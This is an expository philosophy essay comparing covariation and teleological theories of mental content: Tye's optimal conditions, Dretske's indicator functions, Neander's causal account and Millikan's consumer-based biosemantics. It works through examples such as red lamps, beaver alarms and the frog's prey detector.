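Perhaps we don't need a general criterion for optimal conditions, and could just point to a case in which everything goes well or list the circumstances that such a case requires.

Cummins explains why covariation theories need ideal conditions. Many cats never cause a thinker's mental symbol for cats, because nobody sees them. If the symbol represented only the cats that did cause it, it might represent black-and-white cats, or one cat in particular. The theorist therefore says that any cat would cause the symbol under ideal conditions. But these conditions seem to require that the thinker pay attention and draw the right conclusions from the right background knowledge, and one can't explain any of this without talking about what her states represent.

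Fodor replied in 1987 that a theory of content needs only the correlation between cats and the symbol. The mechanism behind the correlation may involve inference, but the theory does not have to mention that. Cummins shows that this advice is easy to follow without mentioning meaning. One can pick an occasion on which a cat caused the symbol, call the mechanism responsible M, and say that any cat would cause the symbol if M operated on it in similar circumstances.

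Cummins objects that it doesn't explain anything either. He compares it to an old theory on which a thing's temperature depends on how much "caloric" it contains. A defender of the theory could say that caloric is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. This avoids the circularity of saying that caloric is whatever increases when temperature rises, but we still don't know what caloric is. Similarly, someone who explains optimal conditions by pointing to a successful case has given no principle for extending the example to new cases.

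This argument is aimed mainly at theories that combine covariation with a computational theory of mind. On the computational theory, a person's state covaries with cats because she infers from inner representations that a cat is present. If so, covariation can't also explain what it is to represent. The argument also threatens covariation accounts of perception, because Cummins counts tacit knowledge as well as beliefs. Suppose the visual system uses a stored assumption about how daylight behaves to work out a surface's colour. Then S covaries with red partly because another state represents something about light. Tye could answer that the simplest stages of vision, such as the response of a receptor in the eye, involve no inference, and that content could be built up from there. But covariation could hardly explain the content of the stored assumption, which is present whatever the light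 is like. Tye would do better to deny that the assumption is a representation, and to suggest that perhaps the visual system is just wired in a way that works well in daylight.

Paul Boghossian has argued that, for beliefs, one cannot list the optimal conditions without mentioning other beliefs. Suppose we want conditions in which someone believes that a magpie is present only when one is. Good light and sharp eyes are not enough. If she is convinced that every black-and-white bird in the area is a magpie, she may form the belief when she sees some other bird. If she thinks that a neighbour keeps mechanical magpies, she may see a real one and not form it. Almost any belief can mislead her in combination with others, so there is no limit to the background beliefs that the list would have to exclude. All they have in common is that they lead her to false conclusions about magpies, and to say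 this is to describe them by their contents.

Requiring that she have no other beliefs wouldn't solve the problem. People normally recognise magpies with the help of things they already believe, and someone with no other beliefs might not be able to think about magpies at all.

This argument applies less clearly to experience. Tye holds that experiences are nonconceptual, and many of them don't respond to what people believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has just measured them. A stagehand who knows about the red lamp may still see the white wall as red. If beliefs don't affect which colour state occurs, a list of optimal conditions for that state need not exclude misleading beliefs. The list can include the light, the distance, the direction of gaze and the health of the eyes,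 and it might well be finite.

Pain is a harder case. A cream with no active ingredient can make a burn hurt less if the patient believes it is a painkiller. Since Tye extends his theory to pain, he has to say whether conditions are optimal while she has that belief. Here, unlike in the magpie case, he can describe the belief's effect physically, as a signal that travels down from the brain and weakens activity in the pain pathway. He could then exclude the signal without mentioning the content of the belief. But the brain also sends such signals when nobody is mistaken, for instance when a wounded animal has to run, and they may be part of how the pain system is supposed to work. So Tye can probably avoid Boghossian's problem about content, but he still needs a way to tell proper influences from improper ones.

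Philip Pettit tries to define favourable conditions without listing them. On his account, people identify these conditions through the way they handle disagreement. If two people differ about whether a scarf is red, or one person's verdict changes overnight, they assume that something has interfered and look for it in the lighting, someone's eyes or some other circumstance. The unfavourable factors are those that people would discount in this practice, so nobody has to know them all in advance. This account handles red lamps well, because the person who saw the scarf under the lamp will usually give way once both have looked at it by a window.

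Pettit was trying to explain how people can follow rules in thought, and his account fits that purpose better than it fits Tye's. To notice a disagreement about red, people must already have states that represent something as red, or at least take one another to have them. Bees and newborn babies see colours but don't settle disagreements about them. A social practice may also be the wrong kind of thing to fix mental content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the percent sign and the red octagonal road sign get their meanings from collective arrangements, but people could think about percentages before any such arrangement existed. The practice may also not settle disagreements about fine shades, since the two people who disagreed about the paint chip may find nothing to discount.

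### Conditions that the senses were designed for

In a passage that Martinez quotes, Cutter and Tye say that conditions are optimal for vision when they are of the sort in which natural selection, or some analogous process in an individual's development, designed the visual system to operate. They say the same of the other senses. "Designed" does not imply a designer here. For example, early humans and their ancestors used their eyes mostly in daylight, and the visual systems that spread were those that worked well in it.

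This proposal improves on the other three. It doesn't mention accuracy, so it is not circular on its face. A woman's optimal conditions do not change when she takes a job in a theatre, because they depend on her ancestors' past. The proposal can also favour one of the two arrangements in Speaks's case, if the animal's ancestors had only one of them.

However, development and natural selection can fit a visual system to different conditions. A growing visual system adjusts to what it receives. Suppose a child grew up only under red lamps, and her visual system adapted to them. Natural selection designed her eyes for daylight, but her development fitted them to red light. Since Cutter and Tye allow either process to determine which conditions are optimal, they need to say which takes priority when the two conflict. According to Martinez, they describe their own proposal as vague and schematic.

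There is also a question about whether the conditions include only the perceiver's surroundings or also the state of her visual system. Suppose a fault before birth crossed some nerves in a woman's visual system, so that green surfaces cause S in her and red surfaces cause T. She looks at a lime in daylight. Her surroundings are the sort for which natural selection designed human vision, and S occurs in her if and only if, and because, something green is present. If only surroundings count, S represents green in her, and the fault has caused no error. To say that she misperceives the lime, Tye must include the state of her visual system among the conditions and require it to be working as natural selection designed it to. He would presumably accept this, since he generally describes optimal conditions as those in which the senses work as they should.

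A further difficulty is that human vision evolved in conditions that included dusk, fog, glare and fruit that only looked ripe. Suppose S occurred 1,000 times in some ancestral population, and on 40 of those occasions a pale fruit was lit by red evening light. If every condition in which the system evolved is optimal, S sometimes occurred under optimal conditions when nothing red was present. By Tye's definition, S then doesn't represent red, and since he rules out disjunctions, it may not represent anything. He therefore has to exclude evenings from the optimal conditions. Cummins predicts this problem when he says that covariation theorists must idealize away from every source of error and that no natural description of the conditions will do it.

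Tye cannot exclude the evenings from the optimal conditions merely because S was wrong then, since that would be circular. He could say instead that those occasions didn't help to explain why the visual system spread. The animals that responded to red fruit in daylight ate better, and their responses to pale fruit at sunset didn't contribute to this. This answer is respectable and does not mention content, but it relies on identifying which of the system's past responses natural selection favoured. Knowing that would give Tye most of what he needs to say what the system, and perhaps S itself, is for.

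### Whether Tye's theory becomes a theory of function

Martinez calls the result "a teleosemantics of sorts", a theory that bases content on what things are for. He is right by a common standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories explain the difference between correct and incorrect representation by norms of function, understood as descriptive facts. Tye's theory now does this. When the white wall causes S under the red lamp, S is wrong because of what would cause it in the conditions for which natural selection designed the visual system. Stampe expected this of theories that rely on good conditions.

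The theory still differs from one on which S represents red because S itself has the function of indicating red. Tye uses teleology to specify the optimal conditions, and the content of S then depends on what S would covary with in those conditions, whether or not natural selection favoured S for doing so. Suppose a chemist makes a dye of a more vivid red than anything in nature, and it puts people into a state that none of their ancestors was in. If the dye would reliably cause this state in people with healthy eyes in daylight, and nothing else would, Tye can say that the state represents that shade of red. Someone who ties content to the function of each state would have to derive this state's function from a more general one, such as the visual system's function of registering colours, because no ancestor benefited from the state.

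Tye's requirement is also stricter in one respect, because covariation in optimal conditions must be perfect and living detectors are noisy. Heat alone occasionally sets off a receptor in the eye, and a person in complete darkness may then seem to see a faint flash. This happens in all human eyes, even healthy ones in conditions like those in which they evolved. If these conditions are optimal, the state sometimes occurs without light in optimal conditions, so by Tye's definition it does not represent light. He could exclude the moments when heat sets off a receptor, but he would need a reason other than that the state is wrong at those moments. A theorist who relies on the state's function can say more simply that it is supposed to indicate light and sometimes fails by chance, as a good smoke alarm occasionally goes off without smoke.

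The theories also differ over whether a property must cause the state that represents it. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, compares two theories that assign the function to the state itself. On Karen Neander's theory (2017), a nonconceptual state represents a property if and only if it has the function of being caused by that property. On a probabilistic version, the state needs only the function of covarying with the property, and the property need not cause it. For example, an animal might take shelter when it detects the drop in air pressure that comes before a storm. The probabilistic version allows the animal's state to represent the coming storm, if the state's function is to covary with storms. Tye's definition does not, because the drop in pressure, not the storm, causes the state. Tye is closer to Neander in this respect, but he requires perfect covariation in optimal conditions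 as well as causation, and he assigns the state no function of its own.

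## Dretske's definition: the function of indicating

Tye uses natural selection only to pick out optimal conditions, whereas Dretske uses it to assign a function to the inner state itself. If natural selection favoured a state because it indicated red, the state represents red whenever it occurs, even under a red lamp. Dretske's definition therefore requires an account of how a part of the body can have a function that nobody gave it.

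### Pumping and thumping

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat, but only pumping is its function. Most philosophers who base content on function explain the difference by history. On their etiological account, a thing's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier things of its kind. As Collier notes, animals with silent hearts would have survived just as well, so the selection *of* thumping hearts was selection *for* pumping. In 1991 Neander similarly defined an organ's function, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the creature's ancestors reproduce and thereby caused the selection of the genes behind the organ.

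A thing can therefore have a function that it fails to perform. An atrophied heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, since it descends from hearts that spread because they pumped. Saying that it is supposed to pump describes its past and does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. Functions can also be lost. Natural selection favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions.

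The main rival account, which Cummins proposed in 1975, identifies a part's function with its contribution to what the whole system does. This makes malfunction hard to explain, since a heart that can't pump doesn't contribute any pumping. Some philosophers answer that a malfunction is just a statistically unusual performance. For a theory of content, that answer would bring back the problem with usual conditions, because an error would no longer count as an error if it became common enough.

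### From indicating to representing

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske holds that a system represents a property F if and only if it has the function of indicating F, or providing information about it. The system indicates F by entering different states for different values of F. A thermometer represents temperature, and a particular height of its mercury represents 20 degrees. Likewise, a visual system represents colour, and S is the state it enters for red. Bourget and Mendelovici therefore apply the definition directly to states: a state represents F if and only if it has the function of indicating F.

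McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, illustrates that a device represents only what it has the function of indicating. A long run of thermometer readings below zero may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but the thermometer doesn't represent sweater sales, because indicating them isn't its function. The definition also allows for misrepresentation. If a speedometer points to 50 while the car is doing 60 km/h, it fails to indicate the speed but still represents it as 50 km/h.

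Thermometers and speedometers get their functions from the people who design them. Dretske sets three conditions for a natural function. Indicating the property must be useful to the creature, the information must be available to guide its further responses, and natural selection must have favoured the creature's ancestors because they indicated that property.

Suppose S spread among the ancestors of the woman in the red-lamp example because it indicated red and so led them to ripe fruit. S then has the function of indicating red on all 100 occasions. It performs this function on the 90 occasions when a red surface caused it and fails on the other 10, when it misrepresents a white surface as red. As on Tye's definition, S's content does not change if she works longer hours under the lamp.

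In ancestral daylight, every red surface also had the disjunctive property "red in white light or white in red light", so S indicated both properties. But S was useful because red fruit was ripe. If red light had fallen on pale, unripe fruit, S would have led the animals to it and they would have gained nothing. So S was selected for indicating red, and its indicating the disjunction was a side effect, as the heart's thumping is a side effect of its pumping.

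This also answers Fodor's objection that the learning period Dretske proposed in 1981 would create a sensitivity to the disjunction. A mechanism's function doesn't include everything the mechanism is disposed to do. Evolution likewise created a visual system that a red lamp can fool, but being fooled isn't part of that system's function.

The light at the eye is harder to exclude. The ancestors detected red surfaces by detecting the light they reflected, so natural selection favoured indicating both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature can have determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. There is then no fixed list of nearer signs that its state could represent instead. Even if this works for beliefs, it helps little with experience, because Dretske later held that experiences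 get their content from evolution.

### Inherited and learned functions

Dretske distinguishes two sources of natural functions. Evolution gives a sensory system its systemic functions, and learning gives a creature's states their acquired functions. In his 1995 book, he identifies experiences with states whose representational properties are systemic, and thoughts with states whose representational properties are acquired.

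In *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Skokowski explains the distinction with a child who sees a tree for the first time. Her experience is the same as an adult's who looks at the tree from the same angle, but only the adult believes it is a tree. Most people can also see hundreds of colours, although they have only a few dozen categories for them. If learning those categories fixed what colours look like, all the shades in one category should look the same.

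The red lamp gives another reason to separate the two functions. Suppose a stagehand learns to judge that a surface is white whenever S occurs during a show. S may then acquire the function of indicating white surfaces in the theatre, and her beliefs will be correct. But the surfaces will presumably still look red to her. If acquired functions determined phenomenal character, her training should have made them look white.

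To count as an experience, a systemic state must still supply information to conceptual systems. Early in visual processing, some cells register places where brightness changes sharply, but nobody experiences those cells' signals. Skokowski notes that these early states are too isolated from thought for learning to make them usable in forming beliefs.

If experience depends on systemic functions, it also depends on the distant past. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske accepts that biologically identical creatures could have different experiences if their histories differed. His 1995 view even allows one of them to have no experience at all, which the story of Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person, makes hard to believe.

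### One pointer, two speeds

Dretske's example is a speedometer that registers how fast a car's axle turns. Suppose the axle turns 750 times a minute. With tyres 2.0 metres in circumference, the car covers 1,500 metres a minute, which is 90 km/h. With 2.2-metre tyres, it covers 1,650 metres a minute, or 99 km/h. The pointer moves to the same position in both cars, so their owners have to put different numbers at that position.

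| Tyres on the car | Tyres the dial is marked for | Actual speed | Systemic content | Acquired content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 90 km/h | 750 turns a minute (correct) | 90 km/h (correct) |
| 2.2 m | 2.2 m | 99 km/h | 750 turns a minute (correct) | 99 km/h (correct) |
| 2.2 m | 2.0 m | 99 km/h | 750 turns a minute (correct) | 90 km/h (wrong) |

The pointer's position has the same systemic content in all three cases. Its acquired content changes when an owner renumbers the dial, and is wrong if she fits larger tyres but forgets to renumber it. The systemic content would be wrong only if the mechanism failed, for instance if a slipping cable left the pointer in this position while the axle turned 800 times a minute. Similarly, learning can change what someone believes when S occurs without changing how things look to her.

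The speedometer comparison raises a problem for Dretske. The axle's rotation is related to the car's speed roughly as the light at the eye is related to a surface's colour. If the dial's systemic content is only the axle's rotation, S may represent only light. Skokowski describes even an unmarked dial as representing the car's speed, which would be a better model for experience. But if the car might have either size of tyre, the pointer's position is compatible with both 90 and 99 km/h, so it indicates neither speed.

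Human vision is less limited than this speedometer because it adjusts for illumination. A speedometer that also measured its tyres would put the pointer in different positions in the two cars, and its systemic content could then be speed. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) argues that this ability to track a distant feature through changing stimulation is what distinguishes genuine perception. When a tiger stalks a deer, the image in its eye changes with the distance and the light. The tiger's visual states help it because they track the deer through these changes, so their function is to track the deer. This reply excludes any single kind of light as the content of S, but not the whole set of light patterns that produce S, which was also a problem for Tye.

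The senses of touch and temperature raise a similar difficulty. Dretske identifies the quality of an experience with the property it represents. He imagines a parasite that attaches only to hosts whose surface is at 18°C, and says that anyone who knows what it is to be at 18°C knows the quality of the parasite's experience. McIntyre objects that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. If both experiences represent the water's temperature, their quality cannot be the property represented.

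Dretske could reply that the receptors in the skin have the function of indicating whether heat is entering or leaving it. If one hand has been in water at 40 degrees and the other in water at 10 degrees, and both are then put in a basin at 25 degrees, the first hand loses heat and the second gains it. The two experiences therefore represent different things and can both be accurate. But the warmth seems to be a property of the water, whereas the content this reply gives the experiences concerns the flow of heat through the skin.

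### Neander's definition: what the state is supposed to respond to

Neander gives the function to the sensory system that produces the state. On her definition, a sensory state R represents C, and not something nearer in the causal chain, if two conditions hold:

1. Natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, which means for having C cause it to produce R.
2. If natural selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to something nearer, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

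The second condition is meant to exclude the light at the eye as what S represents. The ancestors' visual systems responded to this light as a means of responding to red surfaces, not the other way around. So S represents red surfaces, and it misrepresents the white wall even though the light is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price and Artiga doubt that this condition is consistent with Neander's basic idea, and Schulte argues that it gives the wrong content in some hypothetical cases and perhaps in some real ones, such as smell.

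Dretske's "indicating" is a correlation, and a state can correlate with something that does not cause it. Suppose that in 100 days there are 10 with storms, and that a barometer's needle is low on 12 days, 9 of them stormy. The probability of a storm is then 0.10 overall and 0.75 when the needle is low. Collier counts this as information about storms because he requires only that a signal change the probability, while Dretske's stricter definition requires the probability to become 1. For Neander, the needle carries information only about the air pressure that moves it.

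The two approaches often agree about properties that always occur together. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire when a small object moves along its own length, as a worm does, and this makes the toad try to catch it. Suppose every such object in the toads' past was brown. Neither approach implies that the cells represent brown, though Fodor thought that natural selection could not distinguish the two properties, since the toad gets fed either way. Neander's definition excludes brownness because it does not make the cells fire. A definition in terms of correlation excludes it because responding to the shape is what helped the toads. The cells would have been just as useful if the prey had had that shape but a different colour, and useless if it had had that colour but a different shape.

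The approaches differ when one property causes the state and another makes the response worthwhile. Suppose the poison in Pautz's example always accompanies the chemical that makes animals spit the fruit out. Neander's definition implies that the animal's state represents only the chemical, since the poison has no effect on whether the state occurs. On Collier's version, the state represents both, because it covaried with the poison by covarying with the chemical, and natural selection favoured it for covarying with both. Collier welcomes this double content because the chemical explains how the nervous system processes the taste, and the poison explains why it is appropriate to spit the fruit out.

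Having two contents may help explain behaviour, but a representationalist has to say which one determines what the fruit tastes like. A similar choice arises over what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly. If the taste presents only one quality, the chemical is the better candidate, since the animal would have the same experience if the fruit were harmless. Neander's definition implies that the content is the chemical, without needing a further rule.

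Some experiences, however, seem to support a definition based on correlation. Ganson objects that people see how far away things are partly from cues that correlate with distance without being effects of it. If so, Neander's definition can't explain how these experiences represent distance. Green argues that Neander's definition also gives the wrong content when someone sees a thing move. The experience seems to present one thing moving through neighbouring places, but on Neander's definition it would represent only that something is in one place and then that something is in the next.

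### Whether natural selection favours indicating

Dretske's definition assumes that natural selection favoured ancestral states because they indicated a property. One might object that selection favoured only the animals' behaviour, since an animal that detects red but doesn't act on it has no advantage over one that can't detect red. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks it could lead to a better theory.

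To see what indicating contributes, suppose an animal finds 100 fruits, 50 of them red and ripe and 50 green and unripe. It gains 2 units of energy from eating a ripe fruit, but eating an unripe one makes it ill, and it loses 3 units.

| What the animal does | Ripe fruits eaten | Unripe fruits eaten | Net energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats when S occurs, and S occurs only for red fruit | 50 | 0 | +100 |
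| Eats half of each kind at random | 25 | 25 | −25 |
| Has S for red fruit but never eats any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An animal that eats just as much but without the correlation loses energy, and one that has the correlation but does not use it gains nothing. So indicating red contributes to survival only when the animal uses the indication. It can still be a function, since a heart's pumping would also be useless if the blood carried nothing the body needed.

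Calling a correlation the function of a state is still somewhat odd, because a correlation is a pattern across many occasions, while a function is usually something a thing does. Neander's definition avoids this oddity because entering S in response to red is something the visual system does, just as pumping is something the heart does.

Dretske once gave evolved functions a smaller role. Laurier (1995), in *Fonction d'indication et sélection naturelle*, attributes to him the view that functions of indicating have explanatory power if they come from individual learning, but not if they come from natural selection. Laurier argues that both kinds have the same explanatory value. This disagreement matters more for experience than for belief. If evolved functions explain nothing, and the phenomenal character of seeing red depends on such a function, it is hard to see how the way a tomato looks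 could help explain why someone picks it.

The philosopher Tyler Burge objects to any attempt to explain accuracy by biological function. He argues that a sensory state can be inaccurate without any failure of function, because dealing successfully with a predator is not the same as detecting it accurately. An animal that flees from a shadow has made a mistake, but its system for avoiding predators may have worked as it should. De Sá Pereira replies that accuracy often does matter to survival. A tiger catches a deer in only one attempt out of five, and would hardly ever catch one if it misperceived where the deer was.

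This reply shows that accurate perception can be useful, but Burge's objection concerns whether each inaccuracy is a failure of function. Dretske can answer more directly by giving the state and the behaviour separate functions. When the animal flees from the shadow, its system for avoiding predators does its job, but the state that was supposed to indicate a predator fails to do so. In the four failed hunts, by contrast, the tiger may have seen the deer accurately. This answer works only if natural selection gave the state a function of indicating.

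Dretske's definition also assumes that the ancestral states indicated well enough for natural selection to favour them for indicating. In the ancestral population described earlier, 40 of the 1,000 occurrences of S were responses to pale fruit at sunset, so the probability of red given S was 0.96. By Dretske's strict definition of indication, S did not indicate red, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for indicating red. He could restrict the claim to daylight, in which S was perfectly reliable. He has some historical reason to choose daylight as the channel condition, since that is when S led the animals to ripe fruit.

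That restriction doesn't help with alarms. Suppose a rustling sound puts an animal into a state that makes it flee. The state occurs 100 times, but a predator is present only 10 times. Fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when a predator is there loses the animal 100. An animal that flees every time loses 100 units, while one that never flees loses 1,000. Natural selection can therefore favour the state even though nine alarms out of ten are false. There may also be no ordinary circumstances, comparable to daylight, in which every rustle comes from a predator.

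Collier avoids this problem by dropping the requirement of certainty. On his account, natural selection favours animals whose states come closest to the level of reliability that best balances benefits against drawbacks. This is not always the highest level, because greater accuracy has drawbacks of its own. The animal's way of life sets the level, so it is not arbitrary, unlike the thresholds considered earlier. It can be low for detecting predators and high for detecting fruit. The alarm state can therefore represent a predator even if it is wrong 90 times.

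Neander's definition requires no level of reliability, because her notion of information concerns what causes a state on a single occasion. Red surfaces caused S on 960 occasions, and the benefits on those occasions explain why the visual system spread, so the 40 errors at sunset do not affect what S represents. But her definition gives a different result for the alarm. The animal's ears respond to rustling whether or not a predator makes the sound, so the state represents the rustling and is accurate all 100 times. In the 90 false alarms, the animal correctly heard a rustle but had no need to run.

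## Millikan's definition: content fixed by the users of a signal

By Neander's definition, an animal that runs from a harmless rustle has not misperceived anything, since its state represents only the sound. But natural selection favoured running from such sounds only because predators sometimes made them. Ruth Millikan builds this fact into her definition of content. In her 1984 theory, often called biosemantics, a signal represents the condition that had to hold for its users to benefit from responding to it as they do.

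### Producers and consumers

According to Millikan, every representation passes from a producer, which is supposed to generate it, to one or more consumers, which are supposed to respond to it in particular ways. Natural selection or individual learning must have fitted the two to each other. In one of her standard examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps the water is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of a single animal. A frog's visual system produces a certain state when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue is the consumer of that state.

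The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to find out what a signal represents on this theory. In outline, there are three steps:

1. Identify the consumer's function, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier consumers of its kind.
2. Consider only the past occasions on which consumers had that effect and so helped their kind to spread.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumers to succeed in the way they did.

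Diving saved beavers' lives when a predator was near and wasted energy when none was. The dives that helped did so because there was danger, so a splash represents danger at the place and time of the splash. If a beaver splashes because a branch has fallen, the splash still represents danger and is false.

Signals usually belong to a system, and Millikan requires a rule that pairs each signal in the system with a condition. A honeybee returning from a nectar source performs a dance, and the length and direction of part of the dance indicate how far other bees should fly and which way. Suppose each second of this part corresponds to one kilometre. If it lasts 1.5 seconds, it represents nectar 1.5 kilometres away, even if no bee has ever danced for exactly that long, because bees found nectar in the past by following the rule. A similar rule for colour states could give content to the state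 that a new dye causes, although none of our ancestors was ever in that state.

### Normal conditions

Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the way consumers performed their function on the occasions that led their kind to spread. Normal conditions are the circumstances that explain how they did so. These need not be common. Most sperm never meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function, because every sperm that left descendants met one. So danger can be a Normal condition for diving even if most splashes are false alarms.

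Tye's optimal conditions are only background circumstances, such as daylight and healthy eyes. For Millikan, the content is one of the Normal conditions, the one the signal must correspond to. She does not need to describe circumstances in which the signal is always right.

Unlike Tye and Dretske, Millikan doesn't have to exclude the cases in which ancestral animals went into S because of pale fruit at sunset. Those mistakes didn't feed the animals, so they don't help to explain why the animals' way of choosing fruit spread.

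Normal conditions may include too much to serve as a signal's content. Beavers escaped by diving only because the pond was deep enough and there was air to breathe when they came up, but a splash doesn't represent either condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that only conditions specific to the signal belong to its content. A predator is much more likely to be near when a beaver splashes, but the pond is no deeper.

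### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose a predator is near a pond on 100 of 10,000 occasions. A watching beaver notices the predator and splashes on 95 of those. It also splashes on 990 of the other 9,900 occasions because it hears a deer, a branch or the wind.

| | Predator near | No predator near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splash | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| No splash | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 splashes are true, just under 9%. Suppose also that a beaver loses 1 unit of energy each time it dives and 100 units each time it fails to dive when a predator is near, and that diving always saves it. A beaver that never dives loses 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, or 1 unit per occasion. A beaver that dives at every splash loses 1,085 units on its dives and 500 on the predators that the lookout missed, for a total of 1,585, or about 0.16 per occasion.

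A beaver that dived on 1,085 occasions chosen at random would still lose about 10,000 units, so the saving does not come simply from diving more often.

Natural selection will therefore favour beavers that respond to the splash, even though more than nine splashes in ten are false alarms. On Millikan's theory, each splash represents a predator, because the 95 dives that saved a beaver from a predator explain why the response spread.

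Tye would need conditions in which the lookout goes into its alarm state if and only if a predator is near. These conditions would have to exclude the 5 missed predators and all 990 false alarms. But a healthy beaver may hear a deer step on a twig on an ordinary evening, and those circumstances seem worse than others only because no predator is there. Dretske's strict definition of indication has the same difficulty, since the probability of a predator given a splash is only 0.088. Both theories make it more natural to say that the alarm state represents a certain kind of noise, in which case the lookout may have been right all 1,085 times.

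Collier's weaker notion of information can accommodate such an alarm, so the example doesn't prove that a theory of content must mention consumers. But a splash raises the probability of a noise as well as the probability of a predator, and splashes were useful partly because they correlated with noises that predators make. A splash would probably have both contents on Collier's account but has only the predator as its content on Millikan's, because diving was never worthwhile when there was a noise but no predator.

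Consumers' responses can also distinguish one kind of danger from another. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. In his view, each call is true when the monkeys' response would be appropriate to their survival. This excludes "leopard" as the content of the eagle alarm, since looking up is no defence against a leopard. Whether it yields "eagle" is less clear. Looking up would be appropriate to anything that attacked from above, so "danger from above" fits the response at least as well.

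Because of such examples, many philosophers describe Millikan's theory as saying that consumers alone determine content. She rejects this description, and her later work gives producers a larger role. In 2017 she argued that a representation that arises in the Normal way always carries natural information about what it represents, though in a weaker sense than Dretske's.

### What the frog represents

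A frog will snap at almost anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, this is usually food, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Philosophers have proposed at least three contents for the state that makes it snap, which differ on when the frog is mistaken. The last column of the table covers a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, because such frogs will even try to catch an experimenter's hand.

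| Proposed content | A fly | An edible beetle | A lead pellet | A hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
| a fly | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| frog food | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |

Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot settle which content is right. For the sake of argument, he supposed that in the frog's surroundings, the flies and the small, dark, moving things are the same objects. If snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them just as much, so we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. But if the content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it in physical terms.

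This is one form of functional indeterminacy. In 1995, Neander described another that doesn't depend on two properties always occurring together. Suppose a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes increased their oxygen uptake. This let them graze higher in the mountains, where better pasture made them healthier, and so they left more offspring. Natural selection favoured the change for all of these effects, so its history fits several descriptions of its function. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, feed itself, and so survive and reproduce.

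On Neander's definition, the frog's state cannot represent food, because whether an object is nutritious has no effect on the frog's eye. The state represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error. The frog does misrepresent the hand, which is neither small nor dark.

Millikan asks instead what the frog's tongue mechanism needed in order to feed the frog. Catching small, dark, moving things that weren't food did not feed it, and catching a pale insect would have fed it just as well as catching a dark one. The presence of food therefore explains the mechanism's success, so the state represents food and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Her answer also deals with Fodor's example, because even if two properties always occur together, only one of them may explain why eating an object kept a frog alive.

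Her theory also makes it easier to exclude the light at the eye, which both Tye and Dretske had difficulty doing, because frogs are not nourished by light or by images on the retina. Dretske had raised the problem in 1986 with the example of marine bacteria that cannot survive in water with much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with magnetic north, which steers them down towards mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they may swim upwards and die. On Millikan's theory, the bar magnet causes a misrepresentation, because the bacteria benefited from their magnets only when the magnets led them away from oxygen. Without her theory, one could say that the magnets still correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field.

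Consumers have complex histories too, which makes it harder for Millikan to assign a single content to a state. If the function of the tongue mechanism is to keep the frog alive, it succeeds only if the fly carries no disease and no crow is nearby to eat the frog. The state might therefore seem to represent disease-free food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that it could do so only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing states that correspond to such a specific condition. The visual system would then have to be sensitive to something at the eye that carried information about disease and crows, and there is no such thing.

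This reply may exclude too much. Suppose that, of every 100 small, dark, moving things in the pond, 90 are food and 85 are disease-free food. The frog's state is then nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food in general. Millikan could say that healthy and diseased flies affect the frog's eye in the same way. But a fly and an inedible seed that drifts past may also affect the eye in the same way, and she still thinks the frog is wrong if it snaps at the seed.

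Other philosophers have proposed contents that combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar suggested that the state represents small, dark, moving food. Martinez suggested that it represents the natural kind whose members tend to have all of these properties, roughly the kind *fly*. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts fail to solve the problem and combines Martinez's idea with Millikan's theory. Bergman (2021) thinks we can accept some indeterminacy in the frog's case because it resembles ordinary vagueness and need not spread to people's beliefs and desires. The debate continues. Millikan (2024) returned to the example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, and Withrington (2024) offered a "causal-behavioral" theory in *Frogs recognize prey*.

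Bergman's tolerance is harder for a representationalist to accept. If the content of an experience determines what it is like, and nothing determines whether the content is *food* or *small, dark and moving*, then nothing determines what the experience is like. This matters if frogs have experiences, and it would matter more if the same problem arose for human vision.

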